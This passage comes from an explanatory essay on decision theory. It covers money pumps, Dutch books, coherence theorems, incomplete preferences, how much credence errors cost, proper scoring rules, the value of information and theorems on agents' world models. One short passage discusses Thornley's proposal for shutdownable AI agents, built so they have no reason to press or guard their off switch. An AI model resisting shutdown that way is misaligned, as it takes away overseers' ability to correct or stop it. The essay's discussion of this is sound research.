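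Gustafsson accepts that this version fails against agents who look ahead, and he designs another that works against them. The dean first offers to let the recruit pay $1, keep A and go home. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap her A for C, also free. Reasoning backwards again, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B. If she prefers A to B by more than $1, she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows she would not have refused them. If a little more or less money never changes her ranking of the contracts, the dean can use a longer version to charge her over $1 million.

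She might escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how this could work. On one, she changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer prefers C to A. He replies that if she has to change her preferences to avoid the pump, this confirms that something was wrong with them. On another, she keeps her preferences and acts against them. But when the dean offers her C for A, she can make the swap without paying, and Gustafsson sees no reason why an earlier decision should stop her. He assumes that the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get.

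We don't have to settle what is rational at that point to know whether she will lose money. If she sticks to the plan, she goes home with A and all her money. But this has a drawback too, since she has refused a free swap to a contract she prefers. Because her preferences are cyclic, whichever contract she ends up with, there is another on the desk that she prefers.

A Dutch book is easier to avoid through foresight. An agent that adds up the cost of the two weather tickets can see that it would be paying £1.10 for a certain £1. It loses only if it judges each ticket separately, or if the bookmaker hides the second ticket until the agent has bought the first. Some versions of the argument require the agent to make each bet, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker one, in which the agent's credences merely make the bets acceptable. In that version, the Dutch book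 shows that the agent values the same money in conflicting ways, even if it never bets.

Even an agent with consistent preferences can lose money if it doesn't look ahead. An exploiter could offer it more and more money in an endless series of trades, but take it all back, with a further charge, if the agent accepts every trade. An agent that wants more money and looks only at the next trade will accept them all. Some philosophers conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much, because money pumps work even against agents with faultless preferences. Gustafsson answers that an agent that looks ahead cannot be required to accept every trade, because if it were, it would foresee the loss and refuse the first one.

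### Whether going in a circle is a loss

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes an imaginary airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveller, because she paid to fly from London to Rome and back and ended up where she started. She isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. An agent might likewise care about the whole history of its contracts, not just the one it holds at the end. For any sequence of behaviour, some utility function ranks that sequence above all others.

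If an agent may care about anything, no sequence of trades can show that it is inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore restricts what an agent may care about. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision.

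The restriction is plausible for the recruit, who would surely be annoyed to learn what the dean had done. But with it, the argument no longer applies to agents with any goal whatsoever. We have to know something about what an agent wants before we can tell whether it is caught in a money pump or paying for something it enjoys. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the argument does not apply to something that has no preferences its choices could thwart.

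### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is about how agents weigh chances. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million. Many would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning halved, so no utility function fits both preferences.

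Suppose that a coin toss will decide whether a person with these preferences gets to play at all, and that a switch determines whether she would play for the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the certain million, and before the toss she pays a penny to move it. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back, so she has spent two cents and the switch is where it started. As with the dean's first scheme, she could avoid this by looking ahead, because she has no reason to pay to move a switch that she expects to move back. Gustafsson offers other money pumps against such preferences that he thinks looking ahead would not prevent.

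Yudkowsky concludes that an agent we cannot view as maximising expected utility always uses a "dominated strategy", meaning one that does strictly worse than another it could have used. He attributes this to a large family of coherence theorems. In a footnote, however, he says that his examples are intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. This doesn't imply that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. Showing that requires a further argument for each axiom, such as a money pump, and each argument has premises that someone can reject. In his book, Gustafsson tries to supply these arguments. He thinks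 money pumps support three of his four axioms and something close to a money pump supports the fourth.

A common reply is that the critics are attacking the wrong theorem. A review below Yudkowsky's essay recommends Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, any rule for acting on observations either matches what a Bayesian with some prior would do or does worse than a Bayesian rule. This theorem does concern dominated strategies. But Wald measured how bad each result is by a single number, which assumes that the agent can rank all the results. His theorem therefore cannot show that leaving some of them unranked is a mistake.

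Thornley is right, then, that the theorems do not establish Yudkowsky's conclusion by themselves. The conclusion could still be true, depending mostly on whether it holds for agents that cannot rank all their options.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

A school leaver has a place on a nursing course and could swap it for one on a teaching course. She doesn't prefer either course, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, a £100 grant for one would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Decision theorists call preferences like hers incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life.

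She can lose money as well. She swaps her nursing place for a teaching place, a trade she has no reason to refuse. Then somebody offers her the nursing place back for £100. She does not prefer teaching to nursing with £100 less, so she has no reason to refuse this trade either. If she accepts, she has paid £100 for the place she started with.

Thornley proposes that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the nursing place when it was free, so she should not now take it for £100. She keeps the teaching place and loses nothing. Unlike the recruit's plan to refuse every contract, this rule never requires her to act against a preference, because she does not prefer paying £100 for the nursing place to keeping the teaching place.

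Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule. The agent discards every available plan that is worse than another and picks any of the rest. It may switch plans later, but only to one that passed the same test earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it can think through the choices ahead, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

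Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump for incomplete preferences. The school leaver can pay £100 to keep her nursing place, which ends the matter. If she refuses, she can keep it for £200. If she refuses that, she can take the teaching place. If she refuses that too, she must choose between keeping the nursing place for free and taking the teaching place for £100. At this last step she might choose either. So at the third step she should take the teaching place, since waiting might cost her £100 and could not get her anything she prefers. At the second step she might pay the £200. To avoid that risk, she should pay the £100 at the start.

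Under Thornley's rule, she need not pay. Once she has refused to pay £100 for nursing, she will not pay £200, and once she has refused the free teaching place, she will not pay £100 for it. Gustafsson agrees that this would block his argument if rationality required agents to stick to their plans unless they preferred to deviate, but he denies that rationality requires this. He says that at the last step she can no longer have the teaching place for free, so paying for it is not irrational.

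Even if he is right, this doesn't make her incomplete preferences harmful. Following the rule doesn't make her worse off, and she can follow it whether or not rationality requires it. A designer could build the rule into an artificial agent. Incomplete preferences harm her only if she has no rule like this.

John Wentworth once held that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but *Why Not Subagents* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that they do. The paper compares an agent with such preferences to a committee in which each member has a veto. For example, a charity that feeds two towns might refuse to trade meals in one against meals in the other. One donor offers ten extra meals in the first town if the charity gives up one in the second, and another donor offers the reverse. If the charity judges each offer separately and refuses both, it forgoes nine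 extra meals in each town. Its members would do better to agree in advance to accept both offers, and the charity would then act more like an agent that can compare meals in the two towns.

If the charity knows about both offers, Petersen's rule already prevents this loss, because accepting both is better for each town than refusing both. In comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that once the agent has chosen a plan, it will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking one option today does not reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick the other in the same situation tomorrow. For offers that the agent did not foresee, its earlier choices may settle some later ones, but Petersen proves that the rule will always leave it free to choose between some options.

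The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI agents that let people shut them down. The idea is that an agent with no preference between being shut down earlier or later would have no reason to spend resources on pressing or protecting its off switch. Wentworth worries about what such an agent does after it has settled on a plan. Petersen says his results do not establish that the agent would accept shutdown, since that depends on further parts of Thornley's proposal.

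More recent work concerns incomplete preferences and risk. Suppose a coin toss puts the nursing place in one envelope and the teaching place in the other. The school leaver may take the left envelope, or the right one with £1 added. The right envelope gives her the same chances of each place, plus £1, so it seems she should prefer it. But however the coin lands, she is comparing one course with the other plus £1, and she has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should still prefer the right envelope. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that agents with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy every principle that seems plausible for choices under risk. One such principle is that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some prize in the first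 to some prize in the second. With enough incomparable prizes, this conflicts with the standard axiom of independence. It does not follow that agents with incomplete preferences have to lose money.

### Degrees of inconsistency

An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is less inconsistent than one with credences of 0.9 and 0.8. If each buys £1 tickets on both outcomes at prices matching its credences, the first loses 10p and the second loses 70p. The size of the sure loss is one natural measure of inconsistency, but it must be adjusted for the stakes, since the first agent would lose £10 with £100 tickets. Another measure is the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest consistent ones. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several such measures and recommends a particular version of the sure-loss, or Dutch book,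 measure and a matching distance measure.

In the rain example, lowering each credence by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The total change is 0.10, the same as the loss in pounds.

This adjustment also makes the agent more accurate whether or not it rains. We can score its credences by adding their squared distances from the truth, where the right credence is 1 in what happens and 0 in what does not, so a lower score is better. If it rains, the score falls from 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. If it stays dry, the score falls from 0.61 to 0.605. Staffel proves more generally that any inconsistent credences can be moved towards consistency in some way that is sure to improve accuracy and reduce the possible Dutch book loss. Konek thinks that Staffel's strategy for explaining why less inconsistency is better needs a small tweak.

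Not every move towards consistency has this effect. Changing the agent's credences to 0.5 and 0.5 would make them consistent, but would raise its score in the rain from 0.41 to 0.5. Babic raises a further difficulty for a view he attributes to Glauber De Bona and Staffel, that agents who cannot be fully consistent should at least come close. An inconsistent agent can become less consistent by updating on evidence in the Bayesian way. How inconsistent it is may therefore depend on what evidence it happened to find, which seems an unfair basis for calling one agent more rational than another.

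### Consistency or performance

Some psychologists think we should judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where the agent uses it, rather than by whether it produces consistent choices. This view is known as ecological rationality. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that inconsistency harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. They add that good rules of behaviour can produce inconsistent choices.

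The dean's recruit may have been using such a rule. Suppose that she always takes the more prestigious of two jobs unless the other pays at least $1,000 more. This rule is quick and sensible, but it produces her cycle. She prefers A to B and B to C for their prestige, because the salaries in each pair differ by only $500, but she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. The rule would serve her well throughout her career unless somebody offered her the three jobs in turn and charged her for each swap.

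Consistent agents can also come to harm, because their beliefs can be badly wrong. If someone's credences in rain and no rain are 0.01 and 0.99, no bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but in a wet country she will often get soaked. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss work on animals by Alex Kacelnik and colleagues, who found that satisfying the axioms of rational choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive.

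This is a good objection to treating consistency as the whole of rationality, but it does not show that inconsistency is safe. The lack of evidence that inconsistency is harmful may be partly due to how few people have a dean who knows their preferences and can keep making offers. An artificial agent that trades all day with strangers is more vulnerable, particularly if they can test it and learn which swaps it will pay for. Robert's choices are also still bad by the ecological standard, since he saves fewer lives than he could.

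Inconsistency can harm an agent only under certain conditions. The agent must have something to lose, and it must face choices in which its inconsistency leads to a loss, whether or not anyone arranged those choices deliberately. It must also be unable to foresee the loss or unable to prevent it.

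## Working out what a mistake costs

An agent can have consistent credences and still make errors that set back its goals. To measure the setback, we need to know what the agent does because of the error. We first find the decision that the error is relevant to. Then we find the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes from one option to another. Finally, we compare the action the agent takes with the best one it could have taken.

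### A single decision

Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that lowers an agent's utility by 3 units, and getting wet lowers it by 10. If the chance of rain is *p*, the agent loses 3 units by carrying the umbrella, whatever the weather, and an average of 10*p* by leaving it at home. The two losses are equal when *p* is 0.3, so the agent should carry the umbrella if rain is more than 30% likely.

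Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. The expected loss is 3 from carrying the umbrella and 5 from leaving it at home, so carrying is best. An agent with a credence of 0.4 underestimates the chance of rain, but 0.4 is still above the threshold of 0.3, so it carries the umbrella and its mistake causes no loss. An agent with a credence of 0.2 leaves the umbrella at home, which raises its expected loss by 5 − 3 = 2. This is an average, since leaving the umbrella makes the agent 7 worse off if it rains and 3 better off if it stays dry.

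The size of an error is a poor guide to how much the agent loses. When the true chance of rain is 0.5, an agent with a credence of 0.9 is off by 0.4 and loses nothing, while an agent with a credence of 0.29 is off by 0.21 and loses 2. An agent with a credence of 0.01 also loses 2, because it takes the same action. Once the credence is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is 10 × |*p* − 0.3|, which depends only on how far the true chance, *p*, is from the threshold. If the true chance were 0.31, even an agent certain of a dry day would lose only 0.1, since the two actions would be almost equally good.

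Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, applies this method to any choice between two options. In his example, Alice loses 1 if she takes an umbrella and it rains, 2 if she takes it and it stays dry, 4 if she leaves it and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it and it stays dry. She loses at least 1 whenever it rains, so we can subtract 1 from both rainy outcomes. This leaves a loss of 2 for taking the umbrella needlessly and 3 for being caught without it. The threshold is the loss from the needless precaution divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 2/5. In the first example the two losses are 3 and 7, which gives 3/10 again. Their sum, 10, measures the stakes. If both losses doubled, the stakes would double but the threshold would stay the same.

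A third option adds another threshold. Suppose the agent could also take a light raincoat, which costs 1 to carry and halves the cost of rain to 5. The agent should then take nothing if the chance of rain is below 0.2, the raincoat if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the umbrella if it is above 0.4. If the true chance is 0.5, a credence of 0.35 now leads the agent to take the raincoat, which has an expected cost 0.5 higher than the umbrella's. The same credence was harmless when the umbrella was the only thing to take. But a credence of 0.25, which used to cost 2, now costs only 0.5. With more options, an error is more likely to change what the agent does, but the change tends to be less drastic.

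Someone working out what a mistake costs can easily pick the wrong decision or the wrong claim. Levinstein points out that someone who would also take an umbrella for snow is betting on rain or snow, and that someone who ignores drizzle is betting on heavier rain. The second person may have the right credence in rain and still choose badly, because she is wrong about how hard it will rain. We can work out the cost of a slip without considering the agent's credence. An agent that decides to take the umbrella and then absent-mindedly leaves it in the hall loses 2, just like the agent that thought rain unlikely.

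Someone judging an agent has to use the chance of rain that the best available evidence supports, because nobody can look up the true chance. The calculation is only as accurate as that estimate.

### Many decisions

An agent usually uses a credence more than once. Its credence in rain may also determine whether it hangs out the washing, moves a picnic indoors or pays for a taxi. Suppose it faces many such decisions. In each one, it loses 10*t* if it takes a precaution, and 10 if it takes none and it rains, so the threshold is *t*. Suppose also that the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

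If the true chance of rain is 0.5 and the agent's credence is 0.4, the agent chooses wrongly only when the threshold *t* is between 0.4 and 0.5. It then skips a precaution worth taking and loses 10 × (0.5 − *t*). This loss ranges from 1 at a threshold of 0.4 to 0 at a threshold of 0.5, so it averages 0.5. One decision in ten has a threshold in this range, so the average loss over all decisions is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

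For any true chance *p* and credence *q*, the share of decisions that the agent gets wrong is |*p* − *q*|, and its average loss on those is 10 × |*p* − *q*|/2. Multiplying them gives the average loss per decision:

10(*p* − *q*)²/2

We get the same answer by integrating 10(*p* − *t*) over *t* from *q* to *p*. The formula also holds if the credence is too high, in which case the agent takes precautions that are not worth their cost. For a credence of 0.2, the formula gives 10 × 0.09/2 = 0.45, which is nine times the previous cost for an error three times as large.

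The credence of 0.4 was harmless when the agent only had to decide about the umbrella. For one decision with a random threshold, it has a 90% chance of being harmless. With ten such decisions, the chance that no threshold falls between 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty, it is about 0.5%. The average loss of 0.05 per decision is still small, but it adds up if the agent, or many copies of it, keeps making the same error.

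### Why small errors usually cost little

The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter. This is because a smaller error changes fewer of the agent's decisions, and in the decisions it does change, the two options are almost equally good.

Something similar happens when the agent chooses a quantity. The courier has to decide when to set out. Leaving earlier wastes her morning, while leaving later risks missing the noon deadline. At the best departure time, moving a minute either way makes almost no difference, because otherwise one of the two directions would be an improvement. Close to the best choice, the loss from being off by *e* is therefore roughly a constant times *e*². If she loses 0.01 by being one minute off, she loses about 1 by being ten minutes off.

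These results require the agent's circumstances to be reasonably smooth. If every decision had a threshold of 0.45, an agent with a credence of 0.4 would lose 0.5 each time, ten times as much as when the thresholds were spread evenly. Utility can also drop suddenly. A courier who has to catch a ferry at noon, and who knows exactly how long the ride takes, can leave at the last possible moment without losing anything, but will miss the ferry by leaving a minute later. A designer who wants to know whether small errors are safe should therefore look for places where many decisions have the same threshold, or where utility drops suddenly.

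### Scoring a credence by its uses

Thresholds will not usually be spread evenly. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) gives a way to compare people who state probabilities, such as weather forecasters, for any simple choice between two options. In Levinstein's version, each threshold *t* has a weight *m*(*t*), which increases with how likely the agent is to face a decision with that threshold and how much is at stake if it does. The expected loss from a credence *q* when the true chance is *p* is the integral of |*p* − *t*| × *m*(*t*) over the thresholds between *q* and *p*. Setting the weight to 10 everywhere gives the formula above.

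We can also calculate how much the agent loses by acting on its credence once we know whether it rained. If it rained, the agent loses out on every decision with a threshold above its credence, because it took no precaution. If it stayed dry, the agent loses out on every decision with a threshold below its credence, because it took an unnecessary precaution. With a weight of 10 everywhere, these losses add up to 5(1 − *q*)² if it rained and 5*q*² if it stayed dry, which is five times the squared distance between the credence and the truth. Staffel's result about making inconsistent credences more accurate also held for squared distances, and these losses give a practical reason to measure accuracy that way when the thresholds are evenly spread.

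A scoring rule penalises a credence according to how things turn out. The rule is proper if an agent always expects its own credence to get a penalty at least as low as any other credence would. Schervish proved that every way of weighting the thresholds produces a proper scoring rule and that, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some weighting.

Some natural measures of accuracy lack propriety. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up the absolute differences between each credence and the truth. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in each colour scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. An agent with a credence of 0 in every colour scores only 1, so it counts as more accurate, although it is certain to be wrong about one of the colours.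 If a measure is derived from the losses from decisions, an agent that knows how the urn works can't expect a better score from credences of 0 than from credences of 1/3.

The weighting depends on what the agent uses its credence for. Levinstein might buy insurance if he thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of his house burning down this year, but not if he thought it was 1 in 10,000, so a difference of less than 0.01 could matter a great deal to him. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't matter, since he would ignore the risk either way. He thinks most of his decisions about rain depend on whether his credence is above or below about one half, and doubts that any depend on whether it is above 0.05. Mistakes about some subjects can also have very little weight overall. We are much more likely to have to bet on whether it will rain than on whether the number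 of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd.

An error in an agent's credence is harmless if no decision it might face has a threshold between that credence and the true chance. For example, if no threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8, a credence of 0.65 does no harm when the true chance is 0.75. But if every range of thresholds has some weight, any error in the credence does at least a little harm on average.

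Levinstein assumes that the agent has consistent credences and maximises expected utility, that neither its actions nor its credences affect whether it rains, and that it does not value any belief for its own sake. The courier who prides herself on knowing every street does not fit the last assumption. We would have to add the 0.01 she loses for each false belief to whatever she loses on her round because of that belief.

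### What information is worth

An agent can also do badly by acting on a reasonable credence that it could easily have improved. Loewer's case for true belief used the result that gathering free information before a decision never lowers an agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it, in a note that was still unpublished when Good wrote and later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

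To prove this, suppose the agent would choose action A without the information. Whatever it learns, it can still choose A afterwards, so the action that then looks best is at least as good as A. This is also true on average over everything it might learn, so the agent cannot expect to do worse than if it had chosen A straight away. If A would be best whatever the agent learned, the two averages are equal and the information has no value.

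An agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain carries its umbrella, because carrying it is a loss of 3 and getting wet would be a loss of 10. A forecast is equally likely to raise its credence to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. At 0.8, the agent still carries the umbrella and loses 3. At 0.2, it leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected loss of 2. The forecast therefore lowers the agent's expected loss from 3 to 2.5, so it is worth 0.5. A weaker forecast that could only move the credence to 0.6 or 0.4 would be worth nothing, because the agent would carry the umbrella in either case.

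The weaker forecast becomes valuable if the agent faces the evenly spread thresholds. An agent that ignores it acts on a credence of 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.6 or 0.4. The expected loss from this error of 0.1 is 0.05 per decision. Free information is worth the expected loss from acting without it, so the weaker forecast is worth 0.05 per decision and the stronger one is worth 0.45.

The decisions an agent expects to face can also affect which of two pieces of information is worth more. In Levinstein's example, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her favourite team will win tonight. She could find out whether Jake is pitching, which would change her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she could take a gamble with a 20% chance of learning the result and an 80% chance of learning nothing. If she expects the thresholds at which her decisions change to be evenly spread, her average penalty is 0.1875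 after finding out about Jake and 0.2 after the gamble, so she should find out about Jake. If most of the weight is on thresholds near 0 and 1, where only near-certainty can change what she does, she should prefer the gamble. The logarithmic scoring rule weights thresholds this way, and it gives average penalties of about 0.56 for finding out about Jake and 0.55 for the gamble.

Good's theorem has conditions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and blames the presuppositions of the proof. One condition is that the information is free in every way the agent cares about, including money and the time it takes to look or think. Thomas Kelly had good reason to avoid hearing how the film ended, since knowing would have spoilt his evening. Another condition is that looking does not change what the agent's success depends on. If a card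 player openly peeks at her opponent's hand, he may play it differently.

The theorem also calculates expected utility from the agent's own credences, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent trusts the stronger forecast, but it actually predicts rain or dry weather at random, while the true chance of rain is always 0.5. Half the time, the agent leaves its umbrella at home and loses 5 on average. This raises its overall average loss from 3 to 4, so the free forecast makes it worse off, although Good's theorem correctly implies that the agent would expect to benefit. The agent's mistake is believing that the forecast is reliable, and we can measure it like any other mistake, as an added loss of 1 per day on average.

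### Models that are wrong where it does not matter

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs more than a credence about rain. It may use a model of the world that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action the agent could take in each state. Such a model may contain thousands of probabilities, and whether an error in one matters depends on what the agent uses the model for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a world model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

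In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, and they often plan with a calculation called a Bellman update. The agent starts with an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state onwards. It then replaces each estimate with the reward it expects at the next step plus the average estimate for the states that may follow, usually discounted slightly for delay. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of estimates if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent that plans using only those policies and estimates gets the same results with either model.

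A hospital robot that delivers medicine might take whichever of two lifts arrives first. The east lift arrives first 10% of the time and the west lift 90%, but the robot's model has these the wrong way round. Both lifts are equally far from the ward, so the robot estimates the same value, say 5, for arriving by either. The average is therefore 5 whichever probabilities the robot uses, and the error of 0.8 in each probability doesn't affect it.

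The hospital then asks the robot to collect a blood sample waiting by the east lift. Success is worth 1. Taking the first lift to arrive is now worth 0.1 on average, but the robot uses its model and estimates 0.9. If there is also a ramp that would take the robot past the sample half the time, and so is worth 0.5, the robot will wrongly prefer the lifts and lose 0.4 on average. Its model is as accurate as before, but the difference between the lifts matters for its new goal.

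As we add policies and estimates to the set, fewer wrong models remain equivalent to the true one. In the extreme case, the policies cover every action in every state, and for each state there is an estimate that assigns 1 to that state and 0 to all others. The update for such an estimate depends on the probability of reaching that state, so only a model with all the right probabilities gets every update right.

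Grimm and colleagues mainly wanted to reserve a model's limited capacity for what matters in planning. They argue that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without being told the rules. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), adds that traditional methods learn a model without regard to its purpose, so the model may capture irrelevant aspects of the environment.

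### How much a general agent has to get right

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain accurate information about how the world works. This limits the view of some researchers that a capable agent might not need a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, proposed that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by just reacting to what it perceives.

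The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can reach every state from every other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent sees which state it is in and does not choose at random. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to one room, then another, then back to the first, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far the agent may fall short.

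From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can then estimate the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *p* is 0.5, the depth is 51 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error in its model is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, this bound rises to about 0.14. For an agent that always does as well as possible at a depth of 201, the bound is 0.05. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have a model with a small error if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

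The proof uses decision thresholds again. Suppose the courier has to repeatedly cross a drawbridge that is up 30% of the time. Before she starts, she has to choose whether her goal is to find it up on at most *r* crossings or on more than *r*. She should choose "more than *r*" if *r* is low and "at most *r*" if *r* is high. The value of *r* at which she switches shows roughly how often she acts as if the bridge were up.

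Suppose she thinks the bridge is up 40% of the time. If she makes one crossing and has to say whether she will find it up, she correctly says no, so her error does no harm. If she makes ten crossings and *r* is 3, she chooses "more than three", which has a 35% chance of success, while the alternative has 65%. If she makes a hundred crossings and *r* is 35, she chooses "more than 35", which has about a 12% chance of success, while the alternative has 88%. The same mistake does more harm as the goals get longer.

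Richens and colleagues also prove that short-sighted agents need no such model. If an agent's goals only concern what happens immediately after its first action, it can choose perfectly even though none of the probabilities can be determined from its policy. This is because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not the probability that it will.

Even far-sighted agents can be wrong about rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the depth is 101 and the agent is perfect, the bound on the error is about 0.0045, more than four times *p*. So an agent can meet the theorem's requirements and still act as if such an event were impossible. This matters for safety because a rare event may do the most damage, and an agent that is good at a wide range of goals may still be ignorant of it.

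The theorem concerns information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say that it does not establish that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. For example, the courier had the street name wrong, but her route contained accurate information about where the house was. A competent agent may therefore have many false beliefs, as long as they do not affect what it does.

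### Later results

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does reasonably well on every goal up to the given depth. Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and improved at about the expected rate as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

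*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results that only require the agent to do well on average, and that also cover agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. One fair bet on an event shows only whether the agent should think it more or less likely than not, just as a single umbrella decision shows only whether a credence is above 0.3. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for *K* lotteries with evenly spread chances. If the agent's average shortfall is δ, the average squared error in the estimated probability is at most 2δ + 1/(4*K*²).

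The first term comes from rearranging the umbrella formula. With stakes of 1, the average loss is half the squared error, so the squared error is twice the average loss. The second term allows for the gaps between the lotteries. If a perfect agent faces only one lottery, the squared error can be as high as 1/4, so we learn very little. With ten lotteries, it is at most 1/400, equivalent to a typical error of 0.05. Nayebi emphasises that these results only concern distinctions that the agent's tasks test. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must tell apart situations that its goals never require it to tell apart.

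*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the original theorem to random choices and limited observation, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two goals always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so a weaker requirement would reveal nothing. Cifuentes notes that the result looks odd for an agent that cannot see anything. It still holds because the goals refer to the real states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corridors apart does no worse for confusing them if none of its goals depend on which one it is in.

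*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea of a uniformly competent agent. It proves that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and the agent is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it falls short by more than δ. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than the best agent to get through some stage, and a goal requires getting through that stage 100 times, its chance of success can be only about 37% of the best possible.

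Lu and colleagues assess each part of an agent's model separately. They test the agent on goals that depend on only one of the model's probabilities, and if it does well, they can bound its error about that probability. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed these tests, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Its errors about the region around the pen did harm only when its task involved writing.

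This kind of result is more useful for judging a real agent because it links particular errors to particular tasks. But the person running the tests must already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them. The method therefore works best in a simulator or where there are plenty of records, and helps least in unfamiliar surroundings, where an agent's errors are hardest to foresee.

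These results all support the conclusion that the more goals and decisions an agent faces, the fewer of its errors are harmless. A designer who gives an existing agent a new task should therefore check its model again, even if the agent has never failed at its old tasks. The courier's mistaken belief about Mill Road did no harm while she only had to ride to a corner she recognised, but it would matter if she had to give a colleague the address over the phone.

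## Deciding how much accuracy is worth paying for

An agent could avoid many of its mistakes by thinking longer, gathering more data or checking its work. But these usually take time or other resources, so an agent that serves its goal well will leave some mistakes in place.

Suppose an agent has an expected loss of 16 if it acts immediately, and each step of thought halves this loss but adds a separate penalty of 1.5.

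| Steps of thought | Expected loss remaining | Cost of thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

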